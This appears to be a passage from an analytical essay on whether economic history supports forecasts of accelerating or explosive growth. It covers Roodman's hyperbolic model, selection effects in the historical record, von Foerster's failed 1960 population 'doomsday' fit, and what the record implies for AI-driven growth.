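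These tests use a model fitted to the whole series, including the figures it then predicts. Roodman therefore repeated them with the model fitted only to the data before each observation, and the pattern became stronger. Even so, the 1820 figure was only a modest surprise. When fitted to data up to 1700, the model gave about a one in ten chance of GWP being that high. The larger problem is that similar surprises occur several times in a row.

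In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano pointed out that the model treats successive shocks as independent, even though a period of stagnation makes further stagnation more likely. The model therefore understates how far history can drift from its expected path, and its standard errors of seven to fourteen years for the explosion date are too small, even if growth does accelerate with scale. Hanson's exponentials do not solve this problem, since recent growth has also been slower than his preferred model implies.

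### What would separate the views

Better population estimates for a few dates between 5000 BCE and 1500 would help most. With the end points used above, smooth curves with B at 0 and at 0.55 differ by a factor of three in 1 CE, so an estimate accurate to within a third could distinguish them. Random shocks make this harder, because if a shock can hold back growth for centuries, a single world history may look steady even when the underlying process accelerates.

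Separate histories of regions that had no contact would be more informative, because each would give an independent test. Roodman considered using them but decided the data were not good enough. Eurasia dominates the world total, so analysing it alone changes little, and the series for the Americas before European contact is too short and uncertain.

Regional archaeological data can support a more explicit test. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* fits two exponentials to the Colombian radiocarbon dates and estimates that the growth rate rose from about 0.008% to 0.10% a year around 3,600 years ago (95% range: about 240 years either side). The later rate is about 13 times the earlier one, with a range of 8 to 22. But the model allows only two constant rates and one change, so it would find a jump even if growth had accelerated gradually.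 A fair test would also fit the same dates with a hyperbolic model that includes shocks, allow for measurement error in the same way, and check which model better predicts data left out of the fit.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) makes this kind of direct comparison for modern productivity. It tests exponential growth against additive growth, in which productivity rises by a fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. Additive growth corresponds to a B of −1 in the growth equation. The paper's method selects the additive model even when that model starts with a low probability. Productivity is only one part of GWP, and the result doesn't extend to the Bronze Age, but the paper shows that researchers can compare rival growth models directly instead of testing one against an alternative that nobody believes.

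The long-run record cannot yet be used to test the growth-mode theory against Roodman's model on equal terms. Roodman knew of no simple set of equations in which the present state of an economy produces the next jump in growth. Someone would first have to write one and add random shocks.

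## How selection shapes the record

The way the record of world output was selected and assembled mostly makes growth seem to accelerate more, or more reliably, than it really does. People can study only a history that produced people able to study it, and only from the traces that survived. They add up regions that grew at different speeds, and they picked this series partly because it accelerates. The curve-fitting described so far treats the result as an ordinary sample of how economies grow.

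### Histories that left nobody to study them

Roodman also fitted his model, which includes random shocks, to a series that starts in one million BCE, with 125,000 people and an output of $50 million a year. The fitted model gives an economy starting there a 97.8% chance of never taking off. When Roodman simulated 99 histories from that point, output exploded in one and never escaped decline in the other 98. In his fit to the series that starts in 10,000 BCE, with an output of $1.6 billion, the chance of never taking off is only about 1 in 6 billion.

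Early economies have trouble growing in the million-year fit because, when an economy is very small, the feedback from output to growth is weaker than the model's constant rate of loss, about 0.004% a year. On Roodman's estimates, the two balance when output is roughly $80 million a year. An economy producing $50 million a year therefore shrinks on average, and needs lucky shocks to grow past that point.

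Roodman offers two explanations for why this result conflicts with what happened. One is that the model is roughly right and humanity was lucky. Nobody studies growth in the histories that dwindled away, so anyone who looks back will find a takeoff, however rare takeoffs are. This is an observation selection effect. If it is the explanation, the record greatly overstates how readily economies take off.

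The other explanation is that Roodman's model is wrong. It leaves out the Malthusian recovery that normally follows a fall in population, so a shrinking economy in the model tends to keep shrinking. It also applies the same parameters before and after the evolution of language.

Which explanation is better depends partly on what survivors can learn from having survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that survivors underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a giant volcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and people survive an eruption 10% of the time. Of 1,000 planets, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those and on all 500 planets without one. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past, so the true risk is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' history. Ćirković and colleagues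 conclude that, for events nobody could survive, a risk estimate based on history deserves no confidence.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion, because survival is evidence that the risk is low. The table shows two groups of planets over eleven periods, again with a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

| | Eruption risk of 1 in 2 per period | Eruption risk of 1 in 11 per period |
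|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Planets where people survive all eleven periods | 14 | 3,900 |
| Of these, planets with exactly one eruption | 5 | 390 |

Survivors on the high-risk planets find an average of one eruption in their past, so their history makes the risk look 5.5 times too low. But hardly any high-risk planets have survivors, and the two effects cancel out. Someone who finds one eruption in eleven periods almost certainly lives on a low-risk planet, and would be right to estimate the risk at about 1 in 11.

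Thomas illustrates the disagreement with a group of centenarians, none of whom has ever had a fatal heart attack. Their survival is little or no evidence that their diet is healthy if a researcher sought them out because they were centenarians, but it is good evidence if the researcher chose them at random when they were young and all of them reached 100. Thomas says that humanity's position matches neither case exactly, but concludes that its long survival counts as evidence. He assumes that people should trust the ordinary chance of an event even when the event affects how many people ever exist, and expects some disagreement about this. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* also argues against correcting for the effect, though its author is extremely uncertain.

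Even if the bias is real, it may be small for a species with a long past. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, because *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the ability to study the past arises by chance in a single step, correcting for selection raises such limits by less than a factor of two. The correction is small because species that face a high risk have to develop science quickly or not at all. If a species typically lasts 1,000 years and would need a million years on average to develop science, the few that succeed will typically have a past of only about 1,000 years. Selection can badly mislead survivors only if science takes a nearly fixed length of time to develop, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues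 find implausible.

Similar reasoning counts against the idea that Roodman's million-year fit is right and humanity was lucky. In the one simulated history that took off, output exploded within 250,000 years, while the real economy stayed tiny for far longer. A single simulated success is weak evidence, but luck explains a takeoff better than it explains such a long wait for one. Thomas's argument also counts against the idea, because if survival is evidence, humanity's takeoff favors a model in which takeoff was nearly certain over one that gave it a 2.2% chance by a factor of about 45. It is therefore more likely that the million-year fit is wrong about early humans than that growth was a fluke.

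This kind of selection hides only catastrophes that leave nobody to study them. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests are still in the record, so forecasters can use it to estimate how often setbacks of that size occur. In Thomas's view, the absence of any total collapse is also evidence that natural extinction is unlikely. It is not evidence about newer dangers, such as nuclear war, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude these from their estimate.

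### Evidence that did not survive

Ćirković and colleagues point out that any bias from the survival of observers comes on top of the ordinary loss of old traces. Archaeologists who counted the surviving traces without allowing for decay would underestimate early populations and overestimate growth since then.

Whether growth would also seem to accelerate depends on how the rate of loss changes as material ages. If decay destroys 2% of the remaining material every century, a population that never changed will appear to have grown by about 0.02% a year at every date, with no acceleration. If material disappears fastest soon after people discard it, the false growth rate rises towards the present, and steady growth looks like acceleration. The usual correction for radiocarbon dates assumes this pattern, so too weak a correction would create false acceleration and too strong a correction would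 hide real acceleration.

Archaeological methods are also better at finding population explosions than crashes, as Birchenall notes. Suppose a population doubles over 400 years, loses half its people to a plague, and doubles again over the next 400. An archaeologist who misses the plague will find one doubling in 800 years, or growth of about 0.09% a year. That average is correct, but the population grew twice as fast when there was no plague. If early societies often grew and crashed like this, part of the later acceleration came from rarer disasters rather than faster invention. Broadberry's finding that British incomes stopped falling back is consistent with this.

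Extinctions also make early populations harder to estimate. Birchenall points out that hunter-gatherer groups often went extinct and that other people later resettled their land, so the area with traces of human life can be much larger than the area people occupied at any one time. Edward Deevey, whose figures many series use for the period before 10,000 BCE, assumed that both the occupied area and the density of people within it kept growing. He later called this work "not very professional". Modern hunter-gatherers live less densely in temperate regions than in tropical forests and grasslands, so spreading into cooler places may have lowered the average density.

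These two assumptions rule out long declines in population in advance, so Deevey's series cannot show whether any occurred. Birchenall argues that they also build acceleration into the data, but that is too strong as a general claim. If area and density each rise at a constant percentage rate, population does too, and it accelerates only if at least one of them speeds up.

Written records may bias growth estimates in the opposite direction. The evidence for ancient populations includes censuses from China and Rome, as Roodman mentions, and only a working state can hold a census. Scholars who use such places to estimate the populations of neighbours without records may overestimate early populations, which would make later growth look slower than it was. Lost evidence therefore doesn't bias the world totals in one known direction, though decay alone tends to exaggerate growth.

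### Acceleration from adding regions together

World growth can accelerate even if growth does not speed up in any region, just as the total does in Hanson's sum of steadily growing sectors. Suppose region i grows at a constant rate gᵢ and produces a share wᵢ of world output. The world growth rate, G, is the average of the regional rates, weighted by those shares:

G = Σ wᵢ·gᵢ

The symbol Σ means that the terms for all regions are added together. A region that grows faster than the world gains share, and one that grows more slowly loses it:

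dwᵢ/dt = wᵢ·(gᵢ − G)

Since the regional rates are constant, world growth can change only because the shares change:

dG/dt = Σ gᵢ·wᵢ·(gᵢ − G) = Σ wᵢ·(gᵢ − G)²

The weighted differences from the average, wᵢ·(gᵢ − G), add up to zero, so the last step can subtract G times their sum without changing the total. The result is the share-weighted variance of the regional growth rates, a measure of how much they differ. World growth rises whenever the regions grow at different rates, because the variance is then positive.

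In the following example, one region grows by 0.02% a year and the other by 0.08%. The faster region starts with a tenth of world output.

| Years elapsed | Faster region's share | World growth per year | Rise in world growth, in percentage points per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.026% | 0.003 |
| 2,000 | 27% | 0.036% | 0.007 |
| 4,000 | 55% | 0.053% | 0.009 |
| 6,000 | 80% | 0.068% | 0.006 |
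| 8,000 | 93% | 0.076% | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 0.079% | 0.001 |

The world growth rate triples in 10,000 years, although neither region's growth rate changes. World output rises about 300-fold over the same period, so a researcher comparing the start with the end would calculate a scale exponent (B) of about 0.2. McEvedy and Jones's population figures for 10,000 BCE, 1 CE and 1500 imply about the same value. The weak acceleration in those figures could therefore arise without any effect of scale. The example favours this explanation, though, because the same region grows fastest for all 10,000 years. Regional radiocarbon records show bursts and plateaus at different times, and world growth accelerates less when the fastest-growing region keeps changing.

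Adding regions together cannot produce an explosion, because the world can never grow faster than its fastest region. It also cannot explain modern growth by itself, because a region that had grown by 1% a year since 1 CE would now be more than 400 million times its original size. Growth must have sped up within regions too, and the full formula for dG/dt then adds the average of those regional accelerations to the variance. Only the variance term is certain to fade once one region dominates, so a forecaster who attributes all past acceleration to scale will expect too much acceleration in future.

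In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Paul Christiano suggests that a jump in world growth may appear when a small group outpaces everyone else and becomes a large part of the world, though growth within the group may have changed more gradually.

The fastest-growing sector of an economy does not always become a larger share of it. In the same comments, Anton Howes, an economic historian who studies the industrial revolution, observes that an invention's effect on total growth depends on the size of the sector it improves. A major advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected the total, because most output came from farms. Farming and manufacturing have both made major advances recently, but they are now such small parts of the economy that total growth barely reflects those advances. A series for total output can therefore hide acceleration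 in some sectors as well as create the appearance of it.

Combining regional figures into a world total also leaves researchers with very few separate cases. About 97% of the world's people lived in Europe, Asia and Africa in 1500, by Kremer's figures. McEvedy and Jones give population estimates for the Americas at only seven dates up to that year. Apart from comparisons between isolated regions, such as Kremer's, researchers therefore have close to one case of long-run growth. Roodman's 36 output figures are successive readings from that case, so they are not independent tests.

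A single history of economic growth is a poor guide to timing if chance matters as much as Roodman's model implies. When he restarted the model in 10,000 BCE, the median date for explosive growth was 1527, and Ben Garfinkel recalls that roughly a quarter of the simulated histories took off before 1 CE. We also can't tell a trend from an accident using one history. Garfinkel thinks, for example, that the industrial revolution might well have happened much later if the Americas had not existed.

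### Why forecasters study this series

Forecasters study gross world product (GWP) partly because it accelerated. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues based their forecast on population, whose growth was then accelerating. Its growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved to about 1% a year by 2020, even though the population had more than doubled. If the growth rate had stayed proportional to population, it would have exceeded 4% by 2020.

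GWP stayed closer to a hyperbolic trend than population did, because rising incomes offset some of the slowdown in population growth. Roodman prefers GWP because he thinks output indicates a society's capacity to innovate better than population does. That reason is reasonable and doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, but he gave it after population had already departed from its own hyperbolic trend. A forecaster who always switches to whichever series is still accelerating will always have a trend that leads to explosive growth.

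Garfinkel's suspicion that hyperbolas usually extrapolate badly applies here. A hyperbola can fit a long period of slow growth followed by fast growth equally well whether the fast growth then accelerates, settles at a steady rate or ends.

Several earlier economies had surges that ended. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel suggests that Rome during its rise, Han China and the Abbasid caliphate may each have grown about as fast as Europe did between 1500 and 1700, when its population rose by roughly half. The energy historian Vaclav Smil regards early Han China as the most inventive society before nineteenth-century Britain. Extrapolating Song China's population boom would not have predicted the losses of the Mongol conquest. More recently, Japan grew very quickly while catching up with richer countries, and then slowed.

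These examples show that a surge can end, but not how often surges end. They are also a selected group, because people remember them as surges that failed. Roodman observes that earlier slowdowns eventually gave way to new bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. World output has since grown far faster than during any of the surges on Garfinkel's list.

The gains from individual technologies run out too. In Howes's example, the first farmers to replace their ploughs with a tractor gain a great deal, later ones gain less, and the gains stop once every farm has one. Other sources of growth have similar limits, since a government can't cut tariffs below zero and a conqueror runs out of land. On this account, long-run growth consists of many such limited gains, and it speeds up when they arrive closer together. The end of any one gain therefore doesn't indicate that total growth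 will slow. A forecaster needs to know whether new gains will keep arriving closer together.

Commenters on Garfinkel's review disagreed about how typical the tractor is. One thought that most industries grow quickly at first, then level off and often decline. Christiano replied that productivity in semiconductors, batteries, farming and manufacturing has improved fairly continuously for decades, and that the number of users is usually what levels off. A third commenter agreed with Christiano and cited published graphs of technological progress. The first commenter thought many of the curves in those graphs levelled off, while the third saw very few that did. Neither ran a statistical test.

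Even for one country, the choice of what to measure can determine whether growth seems sudden. Howes cites Gregory Clark's comparison of what English workers could buy in different centuries. Living standards passed their medieval level only in the nineteenth century if measured by the goods a farm labourer of the time bought, but improved steadily from about 1500 if measured by the goods a middle-class American buys today.

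The choice of series probably distorts the evidence less for world output than for an obscure statistic picked from thousands, because world output is an obvious thing to measure and Kremer's theory gave a reason to expect it to accelerate. To find out how much the choice matters, a researcher could list every economy and technology whose growth had clearly sped up by some past date, such as 1900, and count how many continued to accelerate. The list would have to be based on what people knew at that date, since a list drawn up today would favour the cases that later became famous.

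## What the slowdown since 1960 shows

Researchers made most of the fits described so far after growth had already slowed. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published theirs earlier, in *Science* in November 1960, under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". It can be checked against sixty-six years of later data, the longest test of any extrapolation of the long-run record.

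### The equation behind the date

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that people are different because they communicate. People can form larger and larger coalitions until humanity is, in effect, a single player in a game against nature. If a bigger coalition copes better with hazards, the growth rate rises with population:

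growth rate of N = a·N^(1/k)

N is population, and a and k are constants. This is the growth equation with a scale exponent (B) of 1/k. Its solution is:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

Here t is the year, t₀ is the explosion date and K is another constant. The three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population from about 1 CE to 1958, tried to exclude any that repeated another, and found the best-fitting values. K was 179 billion and k was 0.990, which gives a B of about 1.01. Since k is close to 1, population on this curve is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀.

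The best estimate of t₀ was 2026.87, or mid-November 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years. The exact day, November 13, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

The curve typically differed from the data by only 7%. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict the date when population becomes infinite to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought their own prediction was much better because they had to extend the data by only 4%. That extension was short in years, but on their curve population would double infinitely many times during it, after doubling about five times since 1 CE.

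The fit was also less impressive than it looked. The population estimates were probably less independent than the researchers hoped, because the sources included almanacs, encyclopedias and Walter Willcox, whose work lies behind most of the accepted figures for the years since 1650. The curve gives only about 95 million people in 1 CE, while modern estimates range from 170 to 330 million.

### Ahead of the curve, then far below it

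At first, population grew faster than the equation implied. The equation gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion. In the 1960s and 1970s, it did better than demographers' conventional forecasts, which were repeatedly too low, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists follow-ups that include his own 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

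Later writers disagree about when population left the curve. Scott Alexander, in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), dates it to 1961, while TechSpot dates it to the late 1970s. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern dates it to around 1993. They disagree largely because the growth rate and the total population left the curve at different times.

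| Date | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth per year on the curve | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 3.2 billion | 3.5 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | about 1.2% |
| October 2025 | about 160 billion | 8.25 billion | about 90% | 0.8% |

The recent growth rates and the 2025 population are United Nations figures from DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, but the curve doesn't reach that rate until about 1980, when actual growth had been falling for more than a decade. Actual population was above the curve by then and stayed above it until about 1993. For about 25 years after the peak, anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the equation was working, although growth was no longer accelerating.

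The prediction has clearly failed. StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026) gives a population of 8.30 billion for 2026 and growth of 0.83%. That growth is too slow for the explosion to arrive even by 2032, the end of the error range on the predicted date. With B near 1, the time left is about 1 divided by the growth rate, so the explosion was 47 years away in 1968, which pointed to 2015, and is about 120 years away today. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that the United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, so it may never double again.

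In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms refitted the equation with data up to 2010 and found that the data no longer supported it. He replaced it with curves that level off, but these have five adjustable parameters, so a good fit to past data is again weak evidence about the future.

Birchenall revisited the forecast in an October 2026 essay in *Science*, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. According to TechSpot, adding population figures up to 2023 weakens the link Kremer found between larger populations and faster growth. The new figures cover a tiny part of the timeline but heavily influence the result because they include the largest populations ever. A forecaster who wants to keep the old relationship therefore needs a reason to treat the years since the 1960s as different.

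Output departed from its trend less sharply. In Roodman's series, GWP rose about 14-fold between 1950 and 2019. With his B of 0.55, that increase should have raised the growth rate more than fourfold. Instead, GWP doubled about every 18 years between 1950 and 2000, and the next doubling took 19 years, or growth of about 3.7% a year, so Roodman's model has predicted too much growth at every step since 1960. Some of this growth came from poorer countries catching up with richer ones, which cannot continue indefinitely.

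Alexander showed the same break by plotting GWP doubling times against the number of years before 2020. The points fell close to a straight line until about 1960 and then levelled off. One reader redrew the graph with 2050 or 2100 in place of 2020, and a straight line then passed close to the recent points too. The reader also complained that Alexander had left out some dates, including those around 1 CE. Alexander replied that a graph by Paul Christiano, which used the size of the economy instead of the date, showed the same pattern. The comparison with a 14-fold rise in GWP doesn't depend on a chosen date either, so the slowdown is real even though Alexander's graph makes the earlier trend look neater than it was.

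### Whether it was a forecast at all

Some of von Foerster's defenders think it is a mistake to judge the paper by the doomsday date it predicted. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) replied to Birchenall that the paper was a tongue-in-cheek warning, meant to make people limit population growth before the planet's limits did. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, who worked in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Rocha also argues more broadly that systems that adapt will not keep following the patterns in their past data.

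The archives do not settle the question. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) found that an early draft had people choking to death in 2026, before its authors changed this to being squeezed. Von Foerster defended the article with a straight face for years. He even wrote a withering reply to a letter without realising it was a joke, and had to revise his reply at the last minute.

The paper partly supports Rocha. Its subtitle makes the prediction conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and its last pages propose a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to prevent such growth. The mechanism would have to halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to just over two children, which von Foerster and his colleagues expected to be extraordinarily difficult. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, as MacEachern notes, and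 women have 2.3 children on average. The paper had identified the change that would end the trend, but its equation gave no basis for predicting that the change was about to happen.

They worked out what would follow if the old pattern continued, but the pattern did not continue. The test is the same whether they meant to forecast or to warn.

### The link that broke

As Cohen pointed out to Gibbs, von Foerster did not account for people choosing to have smaller families. In the twentieth century richer parents had fewer children, and extra output raised incomes instead of population.

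A rough calculation shows that a lack of output did not hold population back. GWP in 2019 was $74 trillion, enough to support 35 billion people at the average income of 1950, about $2,100. Von Foerster's curve required about 25 billion. The calculation leaves out whether farms could have fed so many people, which nobody knows.

The curve would have failed eventually even if parents had wanted large families. Alexander points out that population growth has an upper limit, which he simplifies to one doubling per generation. With 25-year generations, that is about 2.8% a year, a rate the curve passes in about 1991. According to Christiano, as Alexander reports it, England first escaped the Malthusian economy around 1650 because technology had begun to improve faster than population could grow.

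Machines did some of the work that the missing people would have done, since one worker with a tractor can do the work of many. But, as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things". Rising output had once supported more people, and so more potential inventors. Now it went into equipment and comfort instead, and the growth rate stopped rising.

Slower population growth is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the slowdown. Population has risen about 2.8-fold since 1960, and a larger share of people now work in research, yet technology has not improved faster. As Jones argued and Alexander acknowledges, ideas must also have become harder to find. The two changes together can account for steady growth.

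Straus reports in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms* that *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, a 2026 working paper by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott, finds that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative concludes from the past 70 years that technology and investment matter as well as demography. This could still be consistent with the broken-link account, because a country with few children can use ideas from abroad, so its own birth rate may have little effect on its technology. The world as a whole cannot import ideas, and a shortage of inventors might take generations to show.

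The timing doesn't settle the question either. Alexander thinks Britain left its accelerating path around 1900 and the world around 1960, which roughly matches the earlier fall in birth rates in rich countries. But if the industrial revolution was a one-off transition, growth should also have levelled off once the transition was largely complete, so the slowdown after 1960 fits both accounts.

### Whether AI could restore the loop

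The simplest conclusion is that the trend has ended and the model is wrong. TechSpot applies this to AI, arguing that a curve can match an accelerating trend for decades without showing that the conditions behind it will last. This objection to extending the fitted curve is hard to answer, because the 1960 equation had a close fit, a small error range and a plausible mechanism, and it still failed within a lifetime.

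Alexander calls his essay "very speculative" and credits most of its good ideas to Christiano. He concludes instead that growth stopped accelerating because society lost its way of turning money into researchers. If AI systems can do research, he argues, society can spend its extra output on building more of them. The systems need not be much cleverer than people, as long as more money buys more research. Neither of the limits on human population applies to them, since their numbers don't depend on family size and a factory can build them in less than a generation. Alexander expects some other bottleneck to stop the process eventually, but only after things have become very strange.

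The algebra is nearly the same as in Kremer's Malthusian model. Suppose an AI worker costs a fixed amount of output to build and run, and firms keep adding AI workers until another would no longer pay for itself. That cost then plays the part that subsistence income played for people, and the scale exponent is again:

B = 1 − (1−α)(1−φ)

As before, φ is 1 if ideas get no harder to find and lower if they do. But 1−α, which used to be land's share of output, is now the share that depends on things nobody can make more of, which could be land, minerals or work that only people can do. If research gets harder as fast as Bloom's study of American research suggests, growth accelerates when this share is a tenth but not when it is a third. If AI workers also become cheaper as technology improves, B is higher in both cases.

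A forecaster therefore has to know how much of the economy AI can take over, what an AI worker costs and how quickly research gets harder. Population estimates for 1 CE contain no information about the first two and very little about the third. Roodman's exponent of 0.55 and von Foerster's of 1.01 come from economies whose workers were people, who needed land and took about twenty years to grow up. An AI economy could have a higher or lower exponent than either, and could also grow at a different rate at a given size.

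The argument for AI-driven growth is thus a theory about AI, and the failure of the 1960 date does not refute it. But the historical curve is not evidence that AI will make growth accelerate again, because people did all the inventing in the period it covers. At most, the record gives some support to the older half of the theory, that more inventors once led to faster growth.

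## What the record can contribute to forecasts of AI-driven growth

Forecasters have mostly used the long-run record to judge how surprising faster growth would be, though a few have also used it to estimate a date for it. Doubts about the data make the estimated dates much less reliable, but they have less effect on judgments about how surprising faster growth would be.

### How forecasters have used the record

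Karnofsky writes in a Cold Takes post that if better data showed that growth had not accelerated continuously, Roodman's extrapolation would need to be replaced. He guesses that the replacement would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century, because the main alternative is a series of growth modes, and Hanson's modes lead to a similar result. Even a slow new mode would be short. If output doubled every two years, 20 doublings would take 40 years. That is more doublings than in any earlier mode, and output would grow about a million-fold.

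This is a good answer to someone who believes in a sequence of growth modes, but a weaker one to someone who believes in a single transition. In Hansen and Prescott's model, for example, growth rose because production stopped depending on land, which can happen only once, so there is no sequence to extend. Karnofsky's argument would then rest on the theory that AI can replace human work.

Davidson asked in 2021 whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss explosive growth this century. He gave some weight to both the steady recent growth in income per person and the long acceleration of gross world product, relying more on steady growth for the near future and more on acceleration for later decades.

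Roodman's fitted model puts the first year of 30% growth at 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson did not adopt these dates. The model assumes a link between output and population that the demographic transition broke, so Davidson judged the model unsuitable for growth after 1900 unless AI systems come to replace workers. That is sensible, but it means the model can't predict when 30% growth will begin, because the timing depends on when such systems arrive, which can't be learned from data on past output.

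Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He multiplied a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of over one third that explosive growth follows. The long-run record is relevant only to the second number, because it makes the feedback between output and ideas somewhat more credible.

In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion. He summarized his takeaway from historical extrapolation as "maybe, maybe not", and said this would not change even if he lost every point in his dispute with Ben Garfinkel. He still considered the conclusion important because many people implicitly assume that the future will be like the recent past. To make a forecast, he looked mostly at what was happening in technology.

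### The chance of another jump

Garfinkel doubted continuous acceleration but did not think this made another jump unlikely. He reasoned that if growth has jumped twice in human history, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50%, depending on one's starting assumptions. That estimate has no time limit. The chance of a jump this century depends on how the forecaster counts opportunities for one.

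One commenter on Garfinkel's review wrote that jumps in growth could be assumed equally likely in every year or during every doubling of output. The choice matters because many of the doublings happened in recent centuries, which make up a small share of the years.

Suppose farming and industry were the two jumps. They happened within about 12,000 years, or one per 6,000 years. On Roodman's figures, output doubled about 15.5 times between 10,000 BCE and 2019, and about 16 times by now, which gives one jump per 8 doublings. There are 74 years left until 2100, and at 2.5% growth output would double about 2.6 times in that period. If jumps arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−r·x), where r is the rate and x is the number of years or doublings ahead:

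- Counting years, the chance is 1 − e^(−74/6,000), or about 1.2%.
- Counting doublings, it is 1 − e^(−2.6/8), or about 28%.

The same two events therefore give answers that differ more than twentyfold. The next table varies the record as well.

| Record used | Jumps counted | Chance by 2100, counting years | Chance by 2100, counting doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 10,000 BCE | Farming and industry | 1.2% | 28% |
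| Since 10,000 BCE | Industry only | 0.6% | 15% |
| Since 1 million BCE | Farming and industry | 0.015% | 22% |

The second row corrects for the record starting at about the same time as farming. Counting a jump that coincides with the start of the record exaggerates the rate of jumps. The third row uses Roodman's longer series, which adds 990,000 years but only five doublings, so the estimate per year falls about 80-fold while the estimate per doubling falls by about a fifth.

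A forecaster has some reason to count doublings rather than years, since an estimate that depends so heavily on where the record begins is hard to justify. Christiano also finds it natural to expect acceleration on a timescale set by the current growth rate. But counting doublings assumes that economic activity, rather than the passing of time, causes jumps. This assumption is close to the theory of growth with scale, and someone who attributes the industrial revolution to British coal and American crops has little reason to accept it.

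Two events are also too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. If a forecaster starts by treating all rates as equally likely, the estimate of 28% rises to 37%. The time since the last jump adds little information. Output has doubled about seven times since 1820, and if jumps come once per 8 doublings on average, the chance of a gap that long is 42%.

At these rates, the chance of another jump passes Garfinkel's 50% in about 2180 if it depends on how many times output has doubled, and in about the year 6200 if it depends on how many years have passed. The first date assumes that output keeps growing by 2.5% a year. If growth stopped, the chance based on doublings would stop rising.

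### A small weight on a hyperbolic forecast

Roodman also suggested that a forecaster who expects ordinary growth can use the record by mixing a little of the hyperbolic forecast into their own.

Suppose the ordinary forecast for average growth between 2026 and 2100 is a bell curve centred on 2.5% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The standard deviation comes from an expert survey that Davidson cites, although it asked about income per person. In the hyperbolic forecast, output almost certainly explodes before 2100, because Roodman's median date for the explosion is 2047, give or take 16 years.

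An explosion exceeds every outcome in the ordinary forecast, so if the hyperbolic forecast has weight w, the median of the mixture is the outcome that exceeds a share 0.5/(1 − w) of the outcomes in the ordinary forecast.

| Weight on the hyperbolic forecast | Median growth per year | Median output in 2100 (2026 = 1) | 95th percentile of output in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50% | 6.2 | 23 |
| 1% | 2.51% | 6.3 | 25 |
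| 5% | 2.57% | 6.6 | no limit |
| 10% | 2.65% | 6.9 | no limit |
| 20% | 2.85% | 8.0 | no limit |

Giving the hyperbolic forecast a small weight hardly changes the median but greatly raises the upper tail. At a weight of 10%, median growth is still about 2.65%. At a weight of 5%, the 95th percentile for output rises from 23 times today's level to infinity.

Any weight above zero also makes the average outcome infinite, as Roodman points out. This infinity is a product of the equation, since no economy could produce infinite output. If output could grow at most 1,000-fold by 2100, a weight of 1% would raise the average from about 8.5 times today's output to about 18 times. If the limit were a million-fold, the same weight would raise the average to about 10,000 times. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the physical limit, about which history contains no information.

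A more basic weakness of the calculation is that the chance of an explosion in the mixture is just the weight the forecaster chose to put on Roodman's model. His curve fits the past equally well whether that weight is 1% or 10%. Later data can correct the choice, but slowly. Roodman's model gives about a 90% chance of a year of 30% growth by 2065, so if no such year had occurred by then, a weight of 10% today should fall to about 1%. The slow growth since 1960 is already a reason to choose a low weight.

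### Whether, when, how fast and how suddenly

A forecast of AI-driven growth combines claims about whether growth can move to a new regime, by when it will do so, how fast growth will then be, and how long the change will take. The long-run record supports some of these claims much better than others.

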